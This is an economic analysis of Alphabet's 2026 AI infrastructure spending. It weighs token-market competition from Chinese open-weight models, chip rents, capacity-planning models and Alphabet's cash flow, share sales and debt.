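Google reported that its models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter for customers who connect their software directly through an API (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is about 320 trillion tokens a week.

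| Traffic | Tokens per week |
|---|---|
| Leading American models on OpenRouter, late September | 14 trillion |
| Leading Chinese models on OpenRouter, late September | 76 trillion |
| All models on OpenRouter, mid-September | 128 trillion |
| Google's models through its own APIs, third quarter | about 320 trillion |

Google alone was therefore handling about four times as many tokens as the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter. Its API traffic had doubled from the first quarter's 16 billion tokens a minute, adding about 160 trillion tokens to its weekly total. The leading Chinese models added about 72 trillion to their weekly total on OpenRouter between late April and late September. If many of Google's customers were leaving for Kimi, new use was more than making up for it.

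The table compares all of Google's direct API traffic with the use of Chinese models through OpenRouter alone. Those models' total use could be several times higher, so the table doesn't show that Google is four times as big as its Chinese competitors. It does show that OpenRouter is too small for us to judge from its data which country is winning the market.

### Tokens are not revenue

Dong Jing reports that open-weight models handled 72% of OpenRouter's tokens in the second week of September but received 27% of the spending. Closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, handled the other 28% of tokens and received 73% of the spending, which is about seven times as much spending per token.

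According to Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was only about fourth by volume in April, with 2.4 trillion tokens, but first by spending, at $25 million a month. MiMo-V2-Pro, from China's Xiaomi, handled 5.5 trillion tokens at about $1.50 per million, which comes to about $8 million.

If customers paid the full $0.98 per million for all of Wood's 76 trillion tokens, they would spend about $75 million a week, or just under $4 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which looks at whole companies instead of one marketplace, finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

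Wood could answer that spending will follow token use. Closed models' share of spending on OpenRouter fell quickly, from 89% in early January to 73% in September. But OpenRouter's token volume has grown 27-fold since November 2025, so even if the average price had fallen by 90%, total spending would have nearly tripled and spending on closed models would have roughly doubled. So far Chinese models have taken more of the growth than of existing sales.

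### Why anyone pays ten times as much

Test scores roughly support Wood's estimate that Kimi K3 performs 95% as well as Claude Fable 5. NeuronFeed gives Kimi K3 a score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. Claude Opus 5, the highest scorer at the time, got 61, so Kimi K3 scored 93% as high.

The price gap is far wider. In *AI价格战愈演愈烈* ("The AI price war grows ever fiercer"), Li Jia reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September at an average of $0.20 per million tokens, 74% less than the previous version. Google charges $2 per million for Gemini 4 Argon, roughly ten times as much. (The comparison is rough because developers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. The two models also differ in ability.)

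A model that is 5% worse can still be a bad bargain at a tenth of the price. Suppose a company gives a model a programming job with 50 steps, and one wrong step ruins the job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such jobs, and one that does so 98% of the time finishes 36%. If the better model costs $5 a job, the cheaper one costs 50 cents, and each failure takes up $100 of an engineer's time, the total comes to about $44 a job with the better model and about $64 with the cheaper one. The cheaper model is a much better buy for sorting customer emails, where a mistake costs a few cents.

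Philippe Rambach, chief AI officer of the electrical-equipment maker Schneider Electric, told Fortune that "quite often you can use relatively cheap models". Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, also reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Yet Dong Jing cites data from the research firm YipitData showing that the average price customers paid per token fell by only 6% in the first five months of 2026, after falling by 39% in the previous six months. List prices were dropping much faster, but large companies were also moving more work to the most expensive models.

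But the premium on any particular model doesn't last. Epoch AI, also cited by Dong Jing, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 75% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly, at about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna now does as well for 0.04 cents a question. Luna is also an OpenAI model, so American labs have been making their own older models obsolete, with little contribution from Chinese ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that costs fall somewhat more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year, which is still enough to wipe out most of the premium on last year's best model.

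To keep charging high prices, a lab has to keep releasing better models, which means paying for more training. The leading labs have kept their prices high so far. According to Li Jia, Jefferies' technology analysts found in September that these labs mostly stayed out of the price war and charged more for each new generation. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expects the leading American labs to be fine, though he wants the United States to have open alternatives of its own.

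The same Jefferies analysts give a reason to doubt that a ban on Chinese models would protect American prices for long. Four models that joined a list of the world's top 14 in September came from Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. One of their developers, Sapiens AI, had raised only about $20 million in total. Such companies save money partly through distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers, which the analysts think is very hard to stop.

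### Selling a model and renting out a machine

The evidence so far is about the price of using a model. Alphabet sells access to models, but it also rents out the computers that run them, including those of other companies. A cheap open-weight model affects these two businesses in opposite ways, though people often treat them as one.

Suppose a customer spends $100 a day on Gemini, and the chips that serve it would rent for $40. The other $60 covers Gemini's training, other costs and profit. The customer then switches to Kimi, which we assume needs the same chips. A hosting company rents them from Google for $40 and charges the customer $45. Google's revenue falls from $100 to $40, but the chips still earn their full rent. If the customer doubles their usage because Kimi is cheaper, the hosting company rents $80 worth of chips, and Google fills more of its data centre despite losing a Gemini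 customer.

Prices in 2026 seem to fit this pattern. While tokens got cheaper, the rent on Nvidia's H200 chip rose by 160% during the year, on the newer B200 by 120% and on the older H100 by 35%, according to Dong Jing. Even the A100, which dates from 2020, rented for more than it did in January. Better software can explain how rents rose while token prices fell. If a chip's output triples and the price of tokens halves, the chip brings in 50% more.

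These rents are the best evidence against the idea that cheap tokens have already made data centres less valuable. But Google may not receive rents this high, because it sells much of its capacity on long contracts and runs many TPUs that nobody else rents out. Rents have also risen this far during a shortage, and can fall once more chips arrive. Molavi sees rising rents and falling token prices as a squeeze on companies that rent chips and sell tokens. Those companies include the AI labs that rent from Google.

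Token sales are probably a modest part of Google Cloud's business. Google doesn't publish its average price, but if its API traffic had sold at $0.98 per million tokens, it would have brought in about $4 billion of Cloud's $30.7 billion in third-quarter revenue. Another halving of the price, with no increase in use, would reduce revenue by about $2 billion a quarter. That is a lot of profit to lose, but Cloud would still have most of its revenue.

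Training is more exposed. Alphabet recovers the cost of Google DeepMind's chips only if better models bring in more money, through Gemini or products such as Search. If the margin on models disappeared, some of that training would no longer be worth doing. Alphabet could rent out the chips, but so could every other company cutting back on training.

### Where do the Chinese models run?

When an American company uses Kimi, the model may run in the developer's own data centre in China, at an American hosting company, in a hyperscaler's cloud or on the company's own server. OpenRouter's token totals don't distinguish between these. The location matters for Wood's argument because an American data centre loses only the model's margin if it hosts Kimi, but loses all the revenue if the work goes to China.

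Google Cloud has offered versions of two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, on its own machines since 2025. A company that won't send its data to China has a reason to use an American host. Google's count of 32 billion tokens a minute covers only its own models, so it doesn't measure how much work the Chinese ones bring in.

Open weights still weaken Google's pricing power. Google decides who can run Gemini, but anyone with enough chips can run Kimi, so Google has to compete on price to host it. Chips are scarce today, so Google can charge a good price for hosting Kimi. In a glut, hosts would undercut each other, and Google would have no exclusive model to protect its margin on that work.

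### When a lower price raises spending

The Jevons paradox, Wood's reason for owning memory-chip makers, can help the data centres too, but only if use grows enough.

Suppose a company buys 10 billion tokens a month at $2 per million, for $20,000, and the price then halves to $1. If the company now buys 15 billion tokens a month, its use rises by 50% but its bill falls to $15,000. It spends more than before only if it buys more than 20 billion. In general, if the price falls by a fraction f, use has to grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − f) for spending to rise.

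Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60%. To make up for that, volume would have to grow to 2.5 times its earlier level, and it has grown by far more.

The result for Google is less clear. Its API traffic doubled between the first quarter and the third. If its average price had fallen 52%, as Silicon Data's index did, its token revenue would have been 4% lower. Over a full year, traffic grew about 4.6-fold, so the price would have had to fall by 78% to cancel the growth. Compounding YipitData's declines of 39% and 6% with the index's 52% gives a fall of about 72%, which would leave Google's token revenue about a quarter higher. This is a pessimistic estimate, because the index also falls when customers of other companies switch to cheap models, even if Google's prices stay the same.

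The owner of a data centre needs demand for chips to grow, which is not quite the same as growth in spending on tokens. If better software lets a chip produce twice as many tokens, customers have to use more than twice as many before they need more chips. Rising rents suggest that they did in 2026, or at least that demand for chips grew faster than supply.

The hyperscalers could still miss out. Jefferies' June research, as Business Today (2026) summarises it, combined the paradox with a move by companies to their own servers. Demand for chips could therefore grow across the industry while the extra chips went into those servers instead of the hyperscalers' data centres.

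### Models that never reach a data centre

By September, Jefferies had gone further. Li Jia describes a report in which the bank argues that small models on companies' own machines could take so much work from the cloud that some data centres become stranded assets, meaning they never earn enough to justify their cost. The report relies partly on a study by researchers at Stanford University and Together AI, a company that hosts open models.

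*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models small enough to run on a powerful personal computer, using about a million questions. Half were real requests to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT requests, another AI model judged whether the small model's answer was at least as good as that of a much larger open model. For the other questions, the study compared the small model's answer with a known correct one.

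The best small model of 2023 succeeded on 23% of the questions, and the best of 2025 on 71%. The figure rose to 88.7% when the researchers picked the best small model for each question. People usually quote that number, but achieving it requires knowing in advance which of 20 models will get the answer right. The best single model also did better on chat (89%) than on one large set of reasoning problems (65%), and small models still failed on about 95% of the hardest reasoning problems.

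Saad-Falcon and colleagues then simulated a day of 80 million questions, sending the easy ones to small models on Apple computers and the hard ones to a large model in a data centre. With perfect sorting, this cut costs by 74% and energy use by 80%, compared with sending everything to the large model. When the sorting was right 80% of the time, the savings were 59% and 64%. Jefferies cites a similar range, 50% to 85%, but describes it as the advantage of small models over large ones. The simulated savings came from a mixed system that still sent at least a fifth of the questions to the data centre.

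Most of the saving came from using a smaller model, and a data centre can run the same model more efficiently. The data-centre chips in the study achieved at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the Apple machine, and one of them used about a seventh of the energy per correct answer. A data centre can also answer many users' questions at once, which makes it several times more efficient again. The local computer's advantage is that its owner may already have paid for it, so an extra answer costs only the electricity.

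The number of questions is also a poor guide to how much computing would leave the cloud. Suppose 80 out of 100 requests are easy and take 1,000 tokens each, and the other 20 are long programming jobs that take 50,000 each. Moving all the easy ones to laptops would remove 80% of the requests but only 7% of the tokens. The study's main results cover single questions with single answers. A smaller test on longer tasks found a similar efficiency gap between local and data-centre chips, but didn't establish how much of that work could move.

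Companies with sensitive data, such as banks, have a reason to use their own machines whatever the cost. They may also want models too big for a laptop, which need AI servers, and Google can now sell them TPU systems. But Google is paid for those systems only once, and the customer's computing fees no longer help pay for the data centres it has already built.

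## Must capacity be built before it is needed?

Porat was talking about long-term investment in general when she said "By the time you need it, it's too late." For data centres, this is true of electricity, fairly true of buildings and much less true of chips, on which Alphabet spends the most.

### What takes longest

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its annual outlook in November 2026. The IEA counts 93 large AI data centres with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about equal to Great Britain's peak electricity demand, as Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. All the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use roughly 1,000 a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Data centre builders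 are all competing for the same equipment.

| What a data centre needs | Usual wait | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the grid | 5 to 10 years in many places | decades |
| New high-voltage line or substation | 4 to 6 years | decades |
| Gas turbine, for power on site | about 5 years | decades |
| Transformer | 2 to 4 years | decades |
| Building | 2 to 3 years | decades |
| High-end memory for AI chips | 1 to 2 years | about 6 years, as part of a server |

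The waiting times for lines and buildings come from O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026), which doesn't always make clear whether a figure is the IEA's own. It gives a wait of two to four years for transformers. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of an earlier IEA report, gives two to three years, and is also the source of the figures for turbines and memory.

A company can build a data center in about half the time it takes to bring a new power line to it. If Alphabet waited for customers to sign before applying for power, a finished building could sit without electricity for two or three years. Alphabet has to apply about now for the power to run any data center it wants operating in 2031.

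Generating power on site doesn't easily solve this problem. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a reliable gas-fired supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and turbines are scarce. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, but *The IEA Weighs in* puts the amount under construction at only 5.6 gigawatts.

Chips arrive sooner, though a shortage of parts is delaying them. The IEA expects the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. A new memory factory takes about two years to start production, and manufacturers are wary of building many. Intel has also been short of packaging parts, which include substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia wants 2.5 times the present substrate capacity over three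 years. Buyers therefore have reason to order chips early too, but perhaps one or two years early instead of five.

Building capacity late isn't always disastrous, either. As long as another company has spare capacity, Alphabet can rent it, as it is doing now, and the main harm from building late is that it pays too much.

### How much to build

Lead times affect when Alphabet has to decide, but they don't determine how much it should build. Textbooks usually explain the standard model for choosing that amount with the example of a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

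Call the profit lost on each missing unit Cu (the cost of being under) and the loss on each idle unit Co (the cost of being over). One more unit is worth adding as long as

chance of needing it × Cu > chance of not needing it × Co

The two sides become equal, and the company should stop, when the chance that it can meet all the demand is

Cu / (Cu + Co)

Suppose a company's demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 units. If a missing unit costs three times as much as an idle one, the formula gives 3/4, so the company should build 175 units, three-quarters of the way from 100 to 200. If the two cost the same, it should build 150. If an idle unit costs twice as much as a missing one, it should build about 133.

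Building ahead of demand can therefore be sensible. Idle capacity doesn't prove a mistake, since the company that builds 175 will have some capacity idle three times out of four. But this argument doesn't justify any particular sum. With the same demand forecast, the right amount could be 133 or 175, depending on a ratio that nobody outside Alphabet knows.

Google Cloud's operating margin of 36% gives a rough starting point. If an idle unit still incurred all its costs, Cu would be 36 and Co would be 64, and the company in the example should build only 136 units. That number would be a little higher if we accounted for costs that fall when a machine is idle, such as electricity. Building 175 would make sense only if Alphabet believed that each missing unit costs it more than five times the profit on the sale.

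Alphabet may have to build capacity early. If it runs short, customers may move to Microsoft for good, or Gemini may fall behind for lack of training. These losses could be very large, but they are hard to measure, so an executive who wants to build can always assume they are large enough to justify it.

The model also overstates the loss from idle capacity, because an unsold newspaper is worthless the next day, while Alphabet can still find customers for an empty data centre a year later. Alphabet can also move capacity between its own businesses if one of them needs less than it expected, Ashkenazi said at a Morgan Stanley conference in March. She said about half of the company's machine-learning compute was going to Google Cloud in 2026 (Alphabet, 2026).

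Up to now, Alphabet seems to have built too little. Ashkenazi said it had planned capex of around $75 billion for 2025 but spent $91 billion, partly because demand was higher than it had anticipated. A company that followed the three-to-one rule would be short only a quarter of the time, whereas Alphabet has reported a shortage on five earnings calls in a row. A single surprise in demand could explain all five because, as she put it, there is "a limit to what you can do in a year". Even so, it is hard to argue that the company overbuilt before 2026.

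### The value of waiting

Unlike the newspaper seller, a company can often put off the decision. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain that a company making an irreversible investment gives up the chance to learn more first, and that this chance is worth money.

Suppose a data hall costs $100 million, and in a year the company will know whether AI prices have held up. If they have, the hall will be worth $160 million, and if they haven't, $60 million. At even odds, building today has an expected gain of $10 million. If the company waits, it can choose to build only if prices have held up. It then has an even chance of gaining $60 million and otherwise loses nothing, which is worth $30 million next year, or about $27 million today at 10% interest. Waiting is therefore worth about $17 million more than building now, even though building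 now is profitable.

In this example, building at once is better than waiting a year if the hall would earn more than $17 million in that year, which is more likely in a shortage. It is also better if the company thinks the chance of a rival taking the market in the meantime is above about 63%. The threat of a rival is a good reason to hurry only if the rival is quite likely to get there first and would be hard to dislodge afterwards, which is truer of renting out computers than of selling tokens.

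Long construction times give Porat's line better support than she gave it. The economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange found in *Investment Lags* (1996) that when a project takes years to finish, uncertainty can make it sensible to start sooner. A company that waits for good news misses the first years of the boom, while one that has started can often stop halfway if the news is bad. Stopping is fairly cheap while the company has only a piece of land and a place in the queue for power, but very expensive once the halls are full of chips.

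### Early for power, late for chips

Alphabet can therefore commit to different parts of a data centre at different times. Servers take about 60% of its infrastructure spending. Its accounts spread their cost over about six years, and we can assume that the rest lasts 20. For every $100 of infrastructure, an idle year then wastes $10 of servers and $2 of everything else. A finished data centre with no customers wastes $12 a year, but an empty shell with power wastes only $2. (Networking equipment wears out sooner than buildings, so the real difference is smaller.)

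These costs can go into the stocking model, with the same demand of 100 to 200 units and a profit of $6 a year on each unit that has a customer. If the company has to order everything in advance, the formula gives 6/(6 + 12), or one-third, so it should build 133 units. If it can wait to order the chips until it knows the demand, the formula for the shells gives 6/(6 + 2), or three-quarters, so it should build 175 shells and fill only those it has customers for. Interest on the money would lower both numbers.

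The IEA notes that data-centre owners fill their buildings with servers gradually and often start with a bigger grid connection than they need. Ashkenazi said that Alphabet tries to have its chips arrive when the building is ready, so that neither sits idle for months. A company that buys chips later also gets newer, more efficient ones.

This plan needs chips at short notice, but they may not be available while memory is scarce. A company that buys chips last could have 175 powered shells and too few chips to fill them. The shortage pushes Alphabet to commit early to chips, the part of the data centre that costs the most and loses its value fastest. Power lines require early commitment even in a calm market, but the need to commit early to chips is largely a result of the boom and should fade as suppliers catch up.

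### Google's head start

Porat's historical evidence is Google's 2016 shift to being "AI first". The TPU, which Ashkenazi dates to 2015, is probably the best example of how early investment helped Google, but its history is more complicated than Porat's lesson suggests.

Norman Jouppi and colleagues, who built Google's TPU chip, described its origins in a 2017 paper. Google had discussed special chips as early as 2006 but decided against them because its data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few programs that would benefit. In 2013 it forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to process their speech on ordinary chips. It then designed the TPU and had it working in its data centres within 15 months.

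This was investment ahead of need, and it worked very well. But Google had waited seven years, until it had a specific forecast, and then designed a chip so that it would need to build fewer data centres.

The early bets were also cheap enough that most shareholders would hardly have noticed if "AI first" had come to nothing. Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, only a little more than Alphabet now spends on capex in a day. Alphabet's capex in 2016 was about $10 billion, or 11% of its revenue, and only part of it went to AI. In the third quarter of 2026, capex was 40% of revenue.

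Google's early investment fits the approach Dixit and Pindyck describe, which is to take a small stake in an uncertain technology and spend more once it has proved itself. Porat can fairly reply that the technology has now proved itself and Google is spending more. But the case for today's spending then depends on what Google has learned since 2016 about demand, prices and costs, and the success of the first stake adds little to it.

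One success can't establish the general rule. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to move much of their lives into virtual worlds. Meta built early for that demand, but most people still haven't needed the product, and the division responsible has since lost more than $60 billion. Anthropic, founded only in 2021, didn't have to build early itself. It has trained some of the best models in the world on rented computers, though somebody else had to build those in time.

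Google's early start also did not make it first. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 using a language model design that Google's researchers had published five years earlier. The early investment did give Google the chips and the people to catch up, which is still very valuable.

### If everyone is afraid of being late

Zuckerberg made Porat's point two years before she did, telling Meta's investors in July 2024 that he would rather build capacity before it was needed than too late, because new projects take so long. When every hyperscaler reasons this way, together they may build too much, even though each may be right about its own position.

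The table shows this with invented profits for Alphabet and one rival, in billions of dollars a year.

| | Rival builds moderately | Rival builds heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet builds moderately** | both earn 10 | Alphabet loses 5, rival earns 14 |
| **Alphabet builds heavily** | Alphabet earns 14, rival loses 5 | both lose 2 |

Alphabet does better by building heavily whether the rival holds back (earning 14 instead of 10) or builds heavily too (losing 2 instead of 5). The rival reasons in the same way, so both build heavily and lose money, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. Competition law forbids them from agreeing to build less. In this table, Porat would be right that Alphabet does worse by holding back, and Wood would be right that the industry is destroying capital.

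Companies queuing for electricity behave similarly on a smaller scale. By January 2026, large users in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked the grid operator to connect more than 230 gigawatts, compared with the state's record demand of 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, but a place in the queue costs little compared with what a company could lose by not having one.

The investor Warren Buffett described the hyperscalers' position similarly in July 2026, telling CNBC that some of them were "playing a game they don't want to play" and that "They don't have any choice" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Buffett says AI giants are ‘playing a game they don’t want to play’*). His example was IBM, which had just badly missed its revenue forecasts. He said it would have loved to keep playing the game of the 1930s to the 1960s. The example helps Porat a little, because IBM's old business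 stopped being enough.

Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, also held about $31 billion of Alphabet shares, and Quartz (2026) quotes him as saying of the investment, "I initiated it." The investment is consistent with his remark, because a game that is bad for the players as a group can still have a winner. He thinks Alphabet is more likely to win than 90% or 95% of what Wall Street sells. But he is judging the whole company, including Search and YouTube, so his view is only weak evidence that the data centres will earn back their cost.

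According to Osmonbekov, heavy spending was part of the attraction, because it made the technology companies look more like the railways and utilities that Buffett understands. But people who build early can lose their money, as happened in the history of Berkshire's own railway, BNSF. The Northern Pacific, one of the companies that built its network, went bankrupt in 1875 and again in 1893. The routes survived, and Berkshire took over a profitable railway in 2010. Someone who bought a failed data centre cheaply could similarly use the building and the power line for decades, but would soon have to pay for new chips.

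Suppliers limit how far the race can go in the short run. Analysts estimate that memory makers can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. If the hyperscalers all try to buy more than that, they mainly bid up the price. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. For now, the race may raise the cost of each data centre more than it creates a glut of them. A glut becomes more likely once the new memory factories open.

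When accused of overbuilding, Alphabet usually answers that underinvesting is the greater risk. Pichai seems to have been the first person at the company to say so publicly, on the earnings call of 23 July 2024, Porat's last as finance chief. He argued that if Alphabet built too much, it could still use the infrastructure across its businesses for years, whereas falling behind would do far more harm.

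His first point fits buildings and power lines better than chips. The second is plausible, but it can't be true at every level of spending. In the stocking example with a three-to-one ratio, underbuilding is the greater risk up to 175 units, and overbuilding is after that. Alphabet was spending about $13 billion a quarter on capex when Pichai spoke, and about four times as much by the third quarter of 2026. It may still be below the level at which overbuilding becomes the greater risk, but we can't tell from the principle, which would sound just as reasonable at $100 billion a quarter.

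## What has Alphabet earned on the spending, and how is it paying for it?

Google Cloud's operating profit is running about $30 billion a year higher than in the autumn of 2025, which is the clearest return on Alphabet's spending so far. But Alphabet's total operating profit barely grew between the first and third quarters of 2026, and since the spring its capex has exceeded the cash its businesses bring in. Alphabet has raised far more money from lenders and shareholders than it needed to fill that gap.

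The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Capex | Free cash flow | Google Cloud operating profit | Cloud margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 3.6 | 23.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 27.9 | 24.6 | 5.3 | 30.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.7 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 32.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 44.9 | −5.9 | 8.8 | 35.6% |
| Q3 2026 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 11.1 | 36.2% |

Data centres account for only part of the cash drain. Rijo reports that cash from operations fell by 13% in the third quarter, to $42.3 billion, partly because customers owed Alphabet more and the company was building up its stock of TPU systems. Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine in July. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about minus $3.9 billion.

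Free cash flow will probably be lower in the fourth quarter. Alphabet's forecast implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion for the quarter. If its operations bring in as much cash as they did in the third quarter, free cash flow will be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion.

### Why profit can rise while cash drains away

A company pays for a server upfront, but depreciation spreads the cost over the years the server is used. Suppose a company spends $600 million on servers that last six years and earns $150 million a year from them after running costs. Depreciation is $100 million a year, so the company reports a $50 million profit in the first year even though its cash falls by $450 million. The next year it buys $1.2 billion more of servers, which earn money at the same rate. Its profit triples to $150 million, while its cash falls by another $750 million.

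This company is sound, because each server brings in one and a half times its cost. But you can't tell from its early profits whether the servers will last.

Alphabet's capex rose by 114% in the year to the third quarter, while its depreciation rose by only 49%, from $5.6 billion to $8.4 billion. Depreciation lags partly because it starts only when an asset is ready to use. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter report to regulators, lists $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of June, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. These assets made up 38% of the value of all its property and equipment, and their depreciation had not yet started to reduce profit.

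Even the capex figures lag spending a little, because they count only cash paid. At the end of June, Alphabet owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

### The bill for $200 billion

If 60% of the spending again goes on servers that last six years and the rest on assets that last 20, $200 billion of spending would add $24 billion a year to depreciation. Servers would account for $20 billion of that, on $120 billion of spending, and the other assets for $4 billion, on $80 billion. Alphabet now records about $33 billion a year in depreciation on everything it owns.

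The charge builds up slowly. If Alphabet spent $200 billion every year, evenly through the year, and put everything into service at once, the new depreciation would be $12 billion in the first year, $36 billion in the second and $60 billion in the third. (Older servers would drop out of the accounts in the meantime, but Alphabet bought those when it was spending much less.)

To get back the $200 billion, Alphabet has to earn an extra $24 billion a year after running costs for as long as the assets last. A 10% return would require about $37 billion a year. If chips are useful for only four years, the break-even figure rises to $34 billion, and the profits Alphabet now reports are too high.

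Google Cloud gets about half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute, so its share of what Alphabet needs to earn on the spending would be roughly $12 billion a year to break even and $18 billion for a 10% return. Cloud's recent growth exceeds both figures. Its operating profit was $7.5 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, equivalent to $30 billion a year, after paying its share of the higher depreciation. If Cloud adds another $30 billion in annual profit and sustains that increase for six years, 2026's spending will have been a good investment for Cloud.

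That would pay only for 2026's capex, and 2027's will need a further increase in profit. Gerut gives a figure of $300 billion for 2027 without saying who expects it. On the same assumptions, that would add $36 billion a year to depreciation. Alphabet itself has said only that the increase will be significant and that it will give details when it reports its fourth quarter.

### Cloud grew, but the total didn't

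Alphabet divides its results among Google Cloud, Google Services (Search, YouTube, subscriptions, phones and the like) and a remainder. The remainder consists mainly of shared AI research and of smaller businesses such as self-driving taxis. These are the operating profits in 2026, in billions of dollars:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 6.6 | 8.8 | 11.1 |
| Google Services | 40.6 | 39.5 | 39.2 |
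| Everything else | −7.5 | −7.6 | −9.7 |
| Alphabet | 39.7 | 40.8 | 40.6 |

Cloud added $4.5 billion a quarter, but declines elsewhere in the company offset nearly all of it. Fines account for some of those declines. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest filing includes a $1.0 billion charge for two fines.

The 30% rise in Alphabet's operating profit over the year overstates the underlying growth, because the third quarter of 2025 included a $3.5 billion charge for another European fine. Without the fines in either quarter, profit would have grown by about 20%, less than the 25% growth in revenue. So the spending hasn't made the company as a whole more profitable per dollar of sales.

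Cloud's margin also leaves out a large cost. Alphabet doesn't charge Cloud for developing its general AI models, such as Gemini. It records that work under "Alphabet-level activities", which lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter, up from $3.4 billion a year earlier. If Cloud had paid for all of those activities, its margin that quarter would have been 12%, not 36%. That would be more than Cloud's share, because Search uses the models too and some of the cost has nothing to do with AI. If Cloud had paid half, its margin would have been 24%. An outside company that sold access to its own models would have to pay for their development before it made a profit.

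### What has AI done for Search?

Search is much bigger than Cloud, so even a small effect of AI on Search matters. It's very hard to say what that effect has been.

Search revenue grew 12% from a year earlier to $63.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with growth of 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Clicks on Google's ads rose by 8%, compared with 13% in the second quarter, and advertisers paid 4% more per click. In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet attributed the growth in Search to people searching more on their phones, advertisers spending more and better advertisements. AI could have contributed to all three, but Alphabet doesn't say how much and may not know.

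Nobody can observe how Search would have done without AI. If 5% of Search revenue would have gone to ChatGPT without Gemini's answers at the top of the page, then AI saves Alphabet about $12.7 billion a year in revenue, none of which appears as growth. But if people who read those answers no longer need to click on an ad, AI reduces Alphabet's revenue, although the company might have lost even more by leaving the answers to its rivals.

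This makes Porat's claim of a return difficult to disprove. Alphabet can credit AI for any growth in Search and argue that any slowdown would have been worse without it. The return on Google DeepMind's share of the compute is even harder to judge because it earns no revenue directly. Cloud remains the best test because its customers pay for what they use.

### Where the money came from

In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's capex was $132 billion, only about $5 billion more than the $127 billion in cash its operations brought in. Over the same period, it raised about $147 billion by issuing bonds and shares. Luke Lango's claim in October that Alphabet was "funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash" fits the third quarter better than the year so far.

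Alphabet used much of the new money for other things. In the first half of the year, it spent about $34 billion on acquisitions, mostly on Wiz, and $22 billion on stakes in private companies. It also added to its reserves. By the end of June it held $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities, but $80 billion of that was SpaceX shares that it couldn't yet freely sell. The other $162 billion could pay for most of a year's capex. Alphabet seems to be raising money for future spending while money is easy to get.

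The June share sale was smaller than it sounded. News reports put it at $84.8 billion, but about $40 billion of that was permission to sell shares gradually at the market price, mainly to pay taxes on employees' share awards. By the end of June, Alphabet had received $49.6 billion in three parts:

- $20.5 billion from ordinary shares that it sold to the public
- $10 billion from ordinary shares that it sold to Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway
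- $19 billion from preferred shares, which pay 6.25% a year and turn into ordinary shares in May 2029

In the third quarter it sold another $12.4 billion of stock.

The share sales diluted existing shareholders only slightly. The ordinary shares sold in June increased the total number of shares by 0.7%, and the preferred shares will add less than 0.5%. The end of share buybacks was a bigger change for shareholders. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026.

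Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion in June. The company then issued another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, which would bring the total to about $127 billion if it repaid nothing. That total is less than ten months of operating profit. In the second quarter, Alphabet's operating profit was about 25 times its interest bill, even including the interest it records as part of the cost of buildings under construction.

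Alphabet has also taken on long-term debt. The dollar notes it issued in 2026 have an average life of 15 years and pay an average of 4.8%, and some of its sterling notes don't fall due until 2126. The long terms protect it in a market panic, but its servers last six years, so it will have to replace them twice before it repays a 15-year loan.

### A trillion dollars of promises

Debt is a fairly small part of what Alphabet has promised to pay. Its commitments totalled $1.08 trillion at the end of September, according to Rijo. Purchase contracts make up $924.4 billion of that, and leases that haven't started yet, mostly on data centres, make up $130.5 billion. Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' payments, which the $1.08 trillion seems to leave out.

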